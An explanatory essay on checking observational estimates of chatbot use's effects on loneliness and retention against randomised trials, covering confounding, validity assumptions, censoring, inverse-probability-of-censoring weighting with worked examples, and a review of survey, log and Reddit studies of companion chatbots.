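# Testing observational estimates of chatbots' effects on users against randomised trials when users drop out

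## Why estimates from chatbot use need checking against experiments

Companies that run chatbots and researchers who study them want to know how regular use affects people. A company may find in its records that its heaviest users are also its loneliest. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both may be true, and this pattern alone doesn't show which. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, examines both directions.

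The company has an observational estimate, which is an estimate of an effect from data in which nobody assigned the treatment at random, such as usage logs or a user survey. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance. Software companies run such trials as A/B tests, in which they switch a feature on for a random subset of users and compare them with the rest. Lu and Wang, in *Benchmarking Observational Studies Against Randomized Trial Evidence*, use "benchmarking" to mean systematically comparing an observational result with the result of a trial on the same causal question. The practice is older than the term, and economists usually trace it to 1986, when Robert LaLonde tested his field's standard statistical methods against an experiment on a job-training programme.

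### Potential outcomes and confounding

Statisticians use "treatment" for anything whose effect they want to know. Here, the treatment A is chatbot use over the next month, with A = 1 for heavy use (an hour a day or more) and A = 0 for light use. The outcome Y is a loneliness score at the end of the month, from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater loneliness.

Each person then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score she would report after a month of heavy use, and Y(0) is the score she would report after a month of light use. The effect of heavy use on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she lives through the month only once. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, set up the same problem for a new Windows feature that each user has either on or off. They call it by its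 traditional name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

Since individual effects are out of reach, researchers settle for averages. The obvious move is to subtract the average score of light users from the average score of heavy users. Writing E for an average and a vertical bar for "among people with", that difference splits into two parts:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] )

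The term before the plus sign is what researchers want to estimate, the average effect of heavy use on the people who use the chatbot heavily. The term in brackets is how much lonelier than the light users these people would have been if they had also used the chatbot lightly. This difference is not an effect of the chatbot, and researchers can't subtract it directly because the logs don't contain Y(0) for any heavy user.

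The term in brackets differs from zero when there is confounding, meaning a difference between treated and untreated people that also affects the outcome. Suppose, for example, that the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and that people who live alone score 60 on loneliness while people who live with others score 40. If 70% of heavy users live alone but only 30% of light users do, heavy users average 54 and light users 46, an eight-point gap due entirely to living arrangements.

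Random assignment removes the problem at its source. If a coin toss decides who uses the chatbot heavily, people who live alone land in both groups at about the same rate, and so do people with every other trait, including traits that nobody thought to record. With observational data the usual remedy is to compare like with like. Let X stand for a person's measured characteristics: age, say, how long she has had her account, and what she mostly uses it for. The conditional effect, which the literature abbreviates to CATE for "conditional average treatment effect", is the average effect among people who share those characteristics:

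CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In the invented example, an analyst who knew which users lived alone could compare heavy with light users separately among those who did and those who didn't, and would correctly find no effect in either group. But a chatbot's usage log doesn't record whether a user lives alone.

### What it takes for an estimate to be right

The conditions under which such a comparison works are well known. Demirel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring*, write them out for a trial and an observational study side by side. Let S mark the study a person belongs to, with S = 0 for the trial and S = 1 for the observational data, so that each study has a conditional effect of its own:

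CATE(x, s) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = s]

Internal validity means that a study's estimate is right for the people in the study. It depends on three conditions, which Miguel Hernán and James Robins call exchangeability, consistency and positivity in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024).

Exchangeability, or the absence of unobserved confounding, is the most demanding assumption. It is written Y(a) ⊥ A | X, S = s, for a = 0 and a = 1, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people in the study with the same measured characteristics X, knowing who uses the chatbot heavily must not help predict how lonely they would be under heavy use or under light use. Random assignment ensures this in a trial. The assumption fails in usage logs if, for example, a break-up leads someone to use the chatbot more and also makes her lonely, and nothing in X reflects the break-up.

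Consistency is the condition that if A = a, then Y = Y(a). For example, the score that a heavy user reports is her Y(1). This is more than a tautology because it requires "heavy use" to be one thing. An hour a day of debugging code and an hour a day of late-night confiding may well affect a person's loneliness differently, and if an analyst codes both as A = 1, Y(1) has no single meaning. Dahabreh, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized trials and their observational emulations*, raise this worry about treatments in general, especially where some versions exist only inside the experiment, and it seems a serious one for chatbot use.

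Positivity, P(A = a | X = x, S = s) > 0, requires both heavy and light users among every kind of person under study. If no retired person in the log is a heavy user, the log contains no comparison between heavy and light use for retired people.

With these conditions in hand, the unobservable becomes observable in two steps:

E[Y(a) | X = x, S = s] = E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a, S = s] = E[Y | X = x, A = a, S = s]

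The first equality uses exchangeability and the second uses consistency, while positivity guarantees that there are people to average over. The final expression depends only on observed data. Subtracting its value for a = 0 from its value for a = 1 gives the conditional effect in study s.

So far nothing connects the two studies. A trial and a log analysis could each be right about its own people and still disagree. External validity closes the gap: people with the same measured characteristics respond alike in both studies. Demirel and colleagues first state a strong form, Y(a) ⊥ S | X, under which both potential outcomes are distributed identically in the two studies once X is fixed. They add that P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0, so that the observational data contain people like those in the trial. When nobody drops out, something weaker will do:

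CATE(x, 0) = CATE(x, 1)

In *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies*, Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2023) use a small model to explain why the weaker form matters in practice: Y = g(X, U) + τ(X)·A + noise, where U is a trait that neither study measured. The trait shifts everyone's baseline through g, but the treatment effect, τ(X), does not depend on it. People who sign up for a study of loneliness may well be ten points lonelier than other users of the same age and habits. If heavy use would add three points for volunteers and non-volunteers alike, the scores differ between the studies but the effects do not. But if heavy use hurts only people with few friends, and the volunteers have fewer friends, the effects differ too and external validity fails.

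Taking part in a trial can itself change how people behave. Participants fill in questionnaires about how lonely they feel, which may prompt some of them to ring a friend. People in a usage log get no such prompt. *Comparing randomized trials* (Chiu and Dahabreh, 2026) calls these "trial engagement effects" and works out when they distort a comparison. If the questionnaires increase contact with friends equally among heavy and light users, the increase cancels out when the two groups are compared. If they increase it mainly among people whose chatbot the researchers have just taken away, the increase becomes part of the trial's estimated effect but is missing from the estimate based on the log.

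### Why a disagreement refutes something

Put the pieces in a row:

trial's estimate at x = CATE(x, 0) = CATE(x, 1) = observational estimate at x

The left-hand equality follows from the trial's internal validity, the middle one from external validity, and the right-hand one from the observational study's internal validity. An analyst cannot check any of these assumptions from the logs alone, but together they imply that two quantities the analyst can compute are equal, apart from sampling error. If the two differ by more than chance allows, at least one assumption is false. A match does not prove the assumptions true, so the comparison can only falsify them.

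A disagreement between a trial and chatbot logs doesn't show which assumption failed. Suppose that among thirty-year-olds who mostly use the chatbot for work, the estimated effect of heavy use is zero in a trial and five points in the logs. The heavy users in the logs may have had lonelier lives to begin with, in ways nobody recorded. Or the logs may be free of confounding, but the people in them have fewer friends than the trial's volunteers, and heavy use really does harm them by five points. Both explanations fit the same numbers. Dahabreh and colleagues call this "somewhat sobering", and they are right that no further analysis of the same data can settle it. An analyst who trusts the trial can at least rule out a flaw in the trial as the cause. Hussain and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement is still worth knowing about, because an effect that varies a lot among people with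 identical measured characteristics is a poor guide to the next such person, even if there was no confounding.

The comparison has to be made at each value of x, the users' characteristics, because overall averages can mislead. If heavy use adds six points for people who live alone and nothing for anyone else, the average effect will be 1.5 points in a trial where a quarter of participants live alone and 3 points in logs where half the users do, and both are correct. Errors can also cancel. If the logs overstate the effect by four points for younger users and understate it by four for an equal number of older ones, the averages will agree even though the estimate for each age group is wrong. Recent methods therefore test the estimates at all values of x together. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) does so across several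 sites, some randomised and some not, and Demirel and colleagues do it for one trial and one observational study.

A trial can check an observational estimate only if both address the same question. *Endocrine therapies and mortality risk in postmenopausal women with breast cancer*, a benchmarking study from medicine, states that when the questions differ, the comparison is irrelevant even if the results match. For example, a trial that assigns people to a voice chatbot or a text chatbot, however well run, cannot check an estimate of how heavy use affects people compared with light use.

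### Why use logs at all

Although trials are much more trustworthy, researchers also use other methods, partly because of cost. Young and Dillon, who both work at Microsoft, observe that good experiments are slow and expensive, and that a company cannot always force a change on its users, or may not want to. More often, a few users opt in to a new feature and the company has to estimate its effect from them. Trials of chatbots also face an ethical limit, since few review boards would let researchers assign lonely people to a year of intense companionship with a chatbot to see whether it harms them.

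Observational studies can also be much larger than trials. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations on the platform, alongside a 28-day trial with 981 participants. If heavy use did serious harm to one person in a thousand, a trial of that size would contain about one such person, and no analysis could distinguish that harm from chance. The logs also capture what people do unprompted and for their own reasons.

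Natural chatbot use leads to confounding because people choose how much they use the chatbot. Phang and colleagues compared "power users", whose voice messages put them among the top 1,000 users on at least one day, with randomly selected users of the same voice feature. Selecting the comparison group at random does not make the study a randomised trial, because the power users still chose their own level of use. The survey appeared as a pop-up that users could ignore, so they also chose whether to respond.

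Logs also cover people whom no trial enrolled. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which participants gave up AI assistants for a while. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser, and be willing to abstain for $40 a week. These rules are sensible for such an experiment, but they exclude new and light users of ChatGPT.

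A trial can therefore serve as a benchmark only where P(S = 0 | X = x) > 0, that is, for the kinds of people it could have enrolled. Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, separate "validation effects", in groups that both the trial and the observational data cover, from "extrapolated effects", in groups that only the observational data cover. In their example, a cancer drug trial enrolled patients with relapsed myeloma, while an observational dataset also included newly diagnosed patients. The trial can expose a bad estimate for the relapsed patients, but an analyst has to assume that a method that worked for them also works for the newly diagnosed. Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them*, checked their analysis of Swedish heart-attack records against a trial's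 one-year results before extending it to three years and to patients the trial had under-represented.

Some of a trial's entry rules can't be applied to usage logs, which can make its results harder to generalise. An analyst can use account age and daily minutes to restrict the comparison to users who would have met those rules, but the logs don't show who would have given up the chatbot for $40 a week. People who would refuse the money are plausibly the most attached, and heavy use may affect them differently. Because the analyst can't distinguish them from people who would accept, this rule threatens external validity even within the group that the trial seems to cover. However, one company's log holds only that company's customers, and Vart (2026) cautions in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that observational data are not automatically more general than a trial.

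This reasoning needs an outcome for every person, but many people stop using the chatbot or leave the trial before theirs is measured. If heavy use makes some people miserable and those people quit, the heavy users who remain will look content in both the logs and the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues, and later Chiu and Dahabreh, derived their conditions for the case in which nobody drops out. Demirel and colleagues addressed dropout, which statisticians call censoring, because mishandling it makes the comparison between the two estimates unreliable. The estimates can disagree even when every validity assumption holds, because people left the two studies in different ways, and they can agree because the losses mask a real bias.

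## When leaving is the outcome and when it hides the outcome

Suppose a user opens a chatbot every day for twelve days and never comes back. If the company is measuring retention, or how long people keep using its product, her outcome is twelve days. If it wants to know how lonely she is at the end of the month, she still has an outcome on day 30, but someone has to reach her to measure it.

In a study of retention, the outcome Y is the time until the user leaves. The analyst may not observe that time because the log ends while the user is still active, because she changes her phone or email address and breaks the link to her earlier records, or because she keeps using the chatbot without logging in. The analyst then knows only that the user stayed at least until a certain day.

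In a study of wellbeing, Y is a score on a fixed date, and leaving matters because that score may then be missing. How often that happens depends on how the researchers collect the scores. Phang and colleagues used a pop-up survey in ChatGPT, which people who had already quit would not have seen. A researcher who instead emails every participant on day 30 can still get a score from someone who quit on day 12.

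### Stopping the treatment and leaving the study

Patients in a drug trial can stop taking the drug and still turn up to every appointment, so medical researchers have long had to separate stopping treatment from leaving the study. An international council of regulators and drug companies wrote the standard guidance, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which the US regulator, the FDA, adopted. The guidance classes stopping the assigned treatment as an "intercurrent event", meaning something that happens after treatment starts and affects how to interpret the measurements, or whether they exist at all. Researchers should decide what such an event means for their question before they design the trial. The guidance treats withdrawing from the study separately, as a source of missing data that the statistical analysis has to deal with.

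The guidance describes five ways to handle a participant who stops. Suppose a trial assigns a woman to an hour of chatbot use a day and measures her loneliness on day 30, but she quits the chatbot on day 12. Under a treatment-policy strategy, the researchers use her day-30 score like anyone else's, so they estimate the effect of assigning people to heavy use when some of them will quit. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate the score she would have had if she had carried on. A composite strategy counts quitting as a bad result in itself, and a while-on-treatment strategy uses her scores up to day 12. A principal-stratum strategy estimates the effect only among people who would keep going if assigned to heavy use. Researchers can't fully identify these people, because participants assigned to light use never had to decide whether to continue heavy use.

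The FDA is wary of the hypothetical strategy for patients who stop because of side effects, and the doubt seems at least as strong for chatbots. If the woman quit because late-night conversations were making her miserable, it's hard to say what "if she had carried on" would mean. The treatment-policy strategy needs fewer assumptions, provided the researchers keep measuring people after they stop. If they don't, they may assume that the quitters' scores resemble those of the people who stayed, but the guidance calls this implausible in many cases and suggests using the scores of people who stopped but kept answering.

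The choice of strategy also matters when comparing a trial with usage logs, because both have to estimate the same effect. An analyst who keeps only the people who remained heavy users all month can't check her estimate against a trial's treatment-policy result.

Unlike retention and loneliness, current satisfaction with the chatbot doesn't exist once a person has stopped using it. She may remember how satisfied she was, but that is a different outcome. Comparing only the people who remain can be misleading. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users rate a chatbot 7 out of 10 and the other 200 rate it 3, for an average of 6.2. The company then releases a version that drives away the 200 and changes nobody else's opinion. The average rises to 7, although no user is more satisfied. The treatment-policy strategy can't be used here because it needs a score from after the person has left. The company could instead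 count leaving as dissatisfaction, or measure satisfaction up to the day each person leaves and also report how many left.

### How a log records a stay

For retention, write C for the time at which observation stops. Demirel and colleagues use the standard notation, in which the data contain two numbers for each person:

Ỹ = min(Y, C), and Δ = 1 if Y ≤ C, or Δ = 0 if not

Someone who leaves on day 12 of a 90-day log has Ỹ = 12 and Δ = 1. Someone still active when the log ends has Ỹ = 90 and Δ = 0. Her Y is right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before she left, so the analyst knows only that Y is greater than 90. A loneliness score that nobody collected is missing without even a lower limit, so the methods below need changes before they can be applied to wellbeing.

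A death has a definite date, but chatbot users rarely announce that they have left, so the analyst has to infer it by choosing an inactivity threshold. She might decide that a user has left after 30 days without activity, and date the departure to the last active day. Her choice of threshold can change the result. Someone who uses the chatbot only on days 1, 3, 20 and 22 left on day 3 under a 14-day threshold, but on day 22 under a 30-day one. A treatment can also change how often people use the chatbot without changing how long they stay. If daily reminders bring people back every few days instead of every three weeks, an analyst with a 14-day threshold will credit the reminders with keeping users who would have stayed anyway.

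A threshold also makes it impossible to tell whether users last seen near the end of the log have left. With 90 days of data and a 30-day threshold, the analyst can't classify a user who last appeared on day 75, because she has been silent for only 15 days. One simple fix is to end everyone's follow-up on day 60, since the analyst can tell by day 90 whether any silence that began by day 60 lasted 30 days. Censoring each recent user on her last active day would keep more of the data, but it would make C depend on how often she visits, and infrequent visitors may be closest to leaving.

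Medical researchers also have to decide when someone has dropped out. In *The association of antidiabetic medications and Mini-Mental State Examination scores in patients with diabetes and dementia*, patients count as dropouts if a year passed after their last cognitive test and they had neither died nor reached the end of the study. By that rule, 1,382 patients (73.8%) dropped out, though a cutoff longer than a year might have given a lower number.

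Logged-out use is a worse problem than the end of the log because the analyst may not notice it. In the log, a user who opens a new account looks the same as one who left. The user is then recorded as having left (Δ = 1) when they should be recorded as censored (Δ = 0), and reweighting the records cannot correct this.

### Why observation stops

Administrative censoring happens because the study ends. If people sign up on different days, C varies between them, but each person's sign-up date fixes it before anyone can tell how long they will stay. Demirel and colleagues give this as a case where the design guarantees that censoring is independent of the outcome. That guarantee may not hold for a chatbot log, because people who joined in launch week have the longest follow-up and may also be keener than those who joined later. C and Y would then rise together unless the analyst accounts for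 sign-up date.

Independent censoring is the more general condition. Given the measured characteristics, the treatment and the study, when observation stops says nothing about the outcome:

Y ⊥ C | X, A, S

Younger users may change phones more often, which breaks the account link, and they may also tire of the chatbot sooner. The condition can still hold if X includes age, but the analyst has to use X. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation*, simulated data in which two measured traits affected both the event and the censoring. At the last time they checked, the true share of people still free of the event was about 0.32. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to draw a survival curve, ignores such traits. Under the heaviest censoring, its estimate was about 0.13 too high, and the error was as large with 5,000 people as with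 100.

In outcome-dependent censoring, whether a user's data is lost depends on the outcome even after accounting for X. A user who is losing interest in the chatbot might opt out of data sharing a week before she quits. In a wellbeing study, people who are becoming lonelier might stop answering questionnaires. Demirel and colleagues also define "global censoring", in which this dependence takes the same form in the trial and the observational data.

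It also matters whether dropping out itself changes the outcome. *On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (Wen, Sarvet and Young, 2025) gives the example of a participant deleting a study app, which ends observation. If the app only recorded data, deleting it doesn't affect how lonely the person becomes, so average loneliness across all participants is the same as it would have been if nobody had deleted the app. If the app also prompted people to ring a friend, the two averages differ, and the researchers have to say which one they want to estimate.

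### What the losses do to an estimate

An A/B test shows the damage clearly because random assignment removes confounding. Suppose a company turns on a memory feature for 1,000 randomly chosen users and leaves it off for another 1,000. Half of the treated users leave on day 10 and half on day 30, so they stay 20 days on average. Three quarters of the controls leave on day 10 and a quarter on day 30, so they stay 15 days on average. The feature therefore adds five days to the average stay.

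On day 20, however, the company loses track of 60% of the remaining treated users and 20% of the remaining controls. Perhaps the feature requires a new login that often breaks the old account link. The analyst sees this:

| | Left on day 10 | Lost on day 20 | Left on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Controls | 750 | 50 | 200 |

She could use the censoring time as the outcome, as if everyone lost on day 20 had left that day:

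Treated: (500 × 10 + 300 × 20 + 200 × 30) / 1,000 = 17

Controls: (750 × 10 + 50 × 20 + 200 × 30) / 1,000 = 14.5

The estimated effect is 2.5 days, half the true effect of 5 days. The estimate is too low because every user lost to follow-up actually stayed for another ten days, and six times as many of these users were in the treated group as in the control group.

Or she could drop the censored users:

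Treated: (500 × 10 + 200 × 30) / 700 ≈ 15.7

Controls: (750 × 10 + 200 × 30) / 950 ≈ 14.2

Now the effect is about 1.5 days. This is even worse, because everyone she dropped was a long-stayer.

The problem would have remained even without differential attrition, the trialists' term for unequal loss rates. If the company had lost 60% of the remaining controls as well, the two methods would have given 3.5 and about 3.4 days. The treated group had more people left to lose on day 20 because the feature worked.

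Demirel and colleagues simulated a valid trial and a valid observational study, with independent censoring in each. When they dropped the censored people or used the censoring times as outcomes, their test wrongly rejected the observational study in at least 90% of runs.

### Weighting people by their chance of staying in view

The usual fix is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting (IPCW), which gives observed people more weight the less likely they were to remain observed. Let G(t | X) be the probability that observation lasts at least until time t for people with characteristics X, within one arm of one study. A person with a recorded departure at time Y gets the weight 1/G(Y | X), and a censored person gets zero weight.

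In the example, nobody vanishes before day 10, so users who leave then have a weight of 1. Only 40% of the treated users who stay past day 20 remain in view, so each of them counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. For the controls the figure is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 200 treated users who leave on day 30 now stand for 500, and the 200 controls stand for 250:

Treated: (500 × 10 + 500 × 30) / 1,000 = 20

Controls: (750 × 10 + 250 × 30) / 1,000 = 15

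The effect is five days again. Chen and colleagues set out the general argument, which for an average stay takes one line:

E[ΔY / G(Y | X)] = E[Y · P(C ≥ Y | Y, X) / G(Y | X)] = E[Y]

The first step replaces Δ with the probability that a person with that leaving time is still being observed when she leaves. Under independent censoring, this probability is G(Y | X), so it cancels.

The company in the example can calculate G directly from its records, because it knows how many users it lost and when. When X includes many characteristics, the analyst has to estimate G instead. She can fit an ordinary survival model with the roles reversed, so that losing track of someone is the event.

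James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky introduced IPCW in 1992. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the work grew out of a familiar clinical observation that patients who stopped coming to the clinic differed from the rest on important risk factors. Robins had realised in 1986 that he could treat censoring as another treatment and ask what would have happened if nobody had been censored. The new estimators met "both surprise and suspicion" because they could use information from after randomisation, and most statisticians believed that one should never adjust for anything the treatment might have affected. IPCW uses such information only to replace the people missing from each arm. In a chatbot trial, this information could include a fall in daily use shortly before the account link broke.

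Researchers can also use the weights when people stop treatment but are still being followed. In *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) analysed a trial in which a large fraction of patients stopped their assigned therapy or switched to the other one. They treated each of these patients as censored from that moment, and weighted the others using measurements of their prognosis over time. Choosing to treat stopping as censoring is one way to carry out the hypothetical strategy, and it works only if the measurements capture why people stopped.

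### Groups nobody follows to the end

The cancellation in the formula works only if G is greater than zero at every time when someone might leave. Suppose the company's log closes on day 25. It then contains no departures on day 30, and weighting the others cannot make up for them. An analyst who takes a weighted average of the recorded departures will find that both groups stay for exactly ten days, and conclude that the feature has no effect.

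Collecting more data doesn't help. In one set of simulations, Chen and colleagues ended follow-up at time 6 and estimated the share of people still free of the event at time 5. The true share was again about 0.32, but an estimator that used only the observed events gave about 0.12, even with 5,000 people and the exact censoring probabilities. Other estimators built from the same weights got the right answer because they didn't rely on events after time 5.

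The way out is to ask a question that the log can answer. The restricted mean is the average of min(Y, τ), the number of days a person stays within a fixed window of τ days. As Tenkorang, Duah and Nyarko (2026), in *Limited Follow Up Overlap in Causal Survival Analysis*, spell out, the analyst knows this quantity if she either sees the person leave or can still observe her at τ. With a window of 25 days, everyone in view on day 25 contributes 25, whenever she eventually leaves:

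Treated: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5

Controls: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 25 = 13.75

IPCW recovers both figures, with weights that now depend on G at min(Y, τ). The effect is 3.75 days, which is less than five because it excludes anything the feature does after day 25. A trial and a log analysis are therefore comparable only if they use the same window. The conditional effect can be restricted to a window in the same way. *SurvHTE-Bench* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a window of length h as E[min(Y(1), h) − min(Y(0), h) | X = x].

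The follow-up window has to be short enough that the analyst could follow every kind of person in the study to its end. People who signed up 20 days before the log closed can't have a recorded 25-day outcome. If X has to include the sign-up date because later users are less keen, the analyst has to shorten the window or leave out the people who signed up too late. Tenkorang and colleagues faced a similar problem in a Dutch breast-cancer cohort and discarded one time horizon before they looked at any results.

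Estimates can also become unstable when some users have a tiny but nonzero chance of staying in view. If one user in a thousand of some type remains, she counts as a thousand people, and the estimate depends on what she does. Tenkorang and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable variance can be infinite even in a randomised trial where everybody has some chance of staying in view. In their example, a single characteristic drives the censoring. The variance bound was 9.2 when that characteristic ranged from −4 to 4, and 8.5 × 10²⁰ when it ranged from −6 to 6.

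Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. In the diabetes study, the cap was 100. Tenkorang and colleagues propose giving less weight to the kinds of people for whom follow-up is poor, which changes the population that the average describes. If an analyst did this for the log but not for the trial, the two averages would describe different populations.

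Weights can also fill in values that never existed. *Trajectories of late-life job insecurity and labor force participation* related people's working lives to their later cognitive scores. Before the cognitive assessment, 12.0% of the participants had died and 22.5% had dropped out. The researchers estimated separate weights for the two losses and multiplied them. Those who dropped out could still have been tested, but those who died had no score to estimate, so the weighted result describes a cohort in which nobody dies. Similarly, if satisfied users were weighted to stand in for those who quit a chatbot, the result would describe what happens when nobody can quit.

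### When the loss depends on the outcome

IPCW also fails under outcome-dependent censoring, and here the analyst gets no warning. In the earlier example, 500 treated users stay past day 20. If 250 of them leave on day 25 and 250 on day 35, the treated average is still 20 days. The company again loses track of 60% of them on day 20, but this time the users who are about to leave are twice as likely to be lost, so it loses 200 of the day-25 leavers and 100 of the day-35 leavers.

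The log then shows 50 departures on day 25 and 150 on day 35. Multiplying by 2.5 scales these to 125 and 375 people. The treated average becomes 21.25 days, and the estimated effect is 6.25 days instead of 5. The log would look the same if 125 users had really left on day 25 and 375 on day 35, with losses occurring at random, so no analysis of these records can distinguish the two cases.

A measured characteristic that explained the losses would solve the problem. If the users about to leave had already cut back their daily use by day 20, the analyst could estimate G separately for people with falling and steady use. Without such a characteristic, she can test how much the estimated effect depends on the assumption. Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, adjust for the measured causes of censoring and then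 vary the strength of the remaining dependence. In the example, the effect is 6.25 days if the day-25 and day-35 leavers were equally likely to disappear, and 5 days if the day-25 leavers were twice as likely to. Which is nearer the truth depends on why people disappeared, and the company would have to learn that from a source other than its log.

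## What the observational studies estimate and whom they miss

Researchers have used platform logs, Reddit posts and surveys to study how chatbot use relates to loneliness and wellbeing, with mixed results. Among users of one companion platform, those who used chatbots more intensely tended to report higher wellbeing. On Reddit, people who took up a companion chatbot went on to write about loneliness more than comparable people did. The studies differ in what they measured and adjusted for, and also in which users had left by the time researchers collected the data.

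### Surveys at a single moment

Character.AI users talk to chatbots that play characters such as mentors, fictional heroes or romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 of its adult users in the United States for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. The researchers scored each person's wellbeing from six questions about topics such as life satisfaction, mood and loneliness. They compared the 11.8% who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots with everyone else, using a regression to adjust for intensity of use, length of use, gender, age and relationship status.

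Companionship users reported lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), while more intense use went with higher wellbeing (0.27). The companionship gap was wider among people who were more willing to tell a chatbot personal things. However, this widening could be due to chance when the researchers classified people by how they described their favourite chatbot (51.0% mentioned a friend, a partner or something similar). The size of the companionship gap also depends on the adjustments, and the coefficient was −0.22 in a model that included the number of close friends and relatives but left out intensity.

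Zhang and colleagues surveyed participants only once and acknowledge that they can't tell cause from effect. They also required participants to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots, which excluded anyone who tried it for two weeks, felt worse and left. About half of those who completed the survey had used it for more than a year.

OpenAI's survey reached more people but had fewer questions about wellbeing. In mid-November 2024, Phang and colleagues collected 4,076 responses to 11 multiple-choice questions, 2,333 from randomly selected voice users and 1,743 from power users. The two groups answered similarly, though slightly more of the power users thought of ChatGPT as a friend or felt more at ease talking to it than to people in person. The researchers could adjust for few differences between users, because ChatGPT didn't record details such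 as gender or earlier experience with AI. The survey appeared as a pop-up only on the ChatGPT website, although the voice feature had launched on phones. It therefore missed people who had quit and heavy voice users who never opened the website.

Other one-off surveys add to the disagreement. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections.

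### Studies that follow people over time

Phang and colleagues also followed their power users' conversations over about three months. A user who entered this group after a day of heavy use stayed in it regardless of later use. For the approximately 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, automated classifiers flagged conversations with emotional content, such as affectionate language or requests for comfort. The researchers calculated the daily share of each user's conversations with a given kind of content and fitted a straight line to those shares. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downwards, but they rose for a small group of users.

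The researchers fitted these lines only for people who had used the voice feature on at least 14 separate days, roughly the top half of the group. This leaves out anyone who became intensely attached within ten days and then quit, as well as anyone who lost interest after a week. The entry rule may also tilt the lines downwards. Users enter on an unusually heavy day, so their later days will tend to look more like their normal ones even if nothing about them has changed (regression to the mean). Phang and colleagues warn that following people only after heavy use may bias what they observed. They also could not tell whether a rising line came from the chatbot or from events in the user's life.

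The Reddit study, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has comparison groups. The researchers looked for users of the companion chatbot Replika among the 10,643 people who posted in Replika's main Reddit forum between January 2023 and February 2025. They counted the 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" as active users. They used the date of each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start date, and collected whatever that person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

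One comparison group came from forums about Amazon's and Google's voice assistants, and the other from general forums about films and cute animals. The general users had no natural start date, so Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned each of them a day on which that person had posted. They then estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with given measured characteristics belongs to the Replika group. These characteristics included how often people posted, which words they used, and how many of their posts showed signs of loneliness or other distress. The researchers compared only people with similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 users of voice assistants and 6,770 general users.

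The researchers also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users:

effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (comparison users after − comparison users before)

Any fixed difference between the groups cancels out, leaving the effect of Replika, provided that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

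In the matched comparison, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 106% relative to voice-assistant users and by 63% relative to general users. The share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 28% and 38%, respectively. The difference-in-differences estimates for loneliness were also positive, at 0.58% and 0.44%. They look much smaller, probably because they are shares of a person's posts rather than relative changes.

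On average, Replika users wrote about loneliness about as much as before (a change of 0.03), while the comparison groups wrote about it less (−0.47 and −0.30). The percentages therefore do not mean that Replika users' writing about loneliness doubled. The estimated harm depends on the assumption that, without the chatbot, Replika users would have improved as much as the comparison groups did. That assumption may hold, but the matching could also have produced the gap. The researchers looked for general Reddit users who seemed as distressed as Replika users, and may have picked people who were having an unusually bad year and then recovered, whereas the Replika users' loneliness may have been longer-lasting.

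Difference-in-differences also can't remove the effect of another change that happens around the start date. One post that Yuan and colleagues paraphrase came from someone who was losing friends and wondered whether Replika could help. Such a person might write more about loneliness over the following year with or without a chatbot.

The Reddit data leave out Replika users who never post about the app. They also leave out what happens to people after they stop posting, because the classifier then has no text to analyse. If someone becomes so unhappy that she leaves Reddit, the average leaves out her worst months.

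For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year, without relying on any one platform. The survey included people who didn't use chatbots socially (only 26% to 30% of participants did at any one time), so people who gave up chatbots could keep answering. Folk and Dunn asked about use over the previous four months and tested whether it predicted how emotionally isolated people felt four months later, and whether isolation predicted later use. They also asked about events such as break-ups and house moves.

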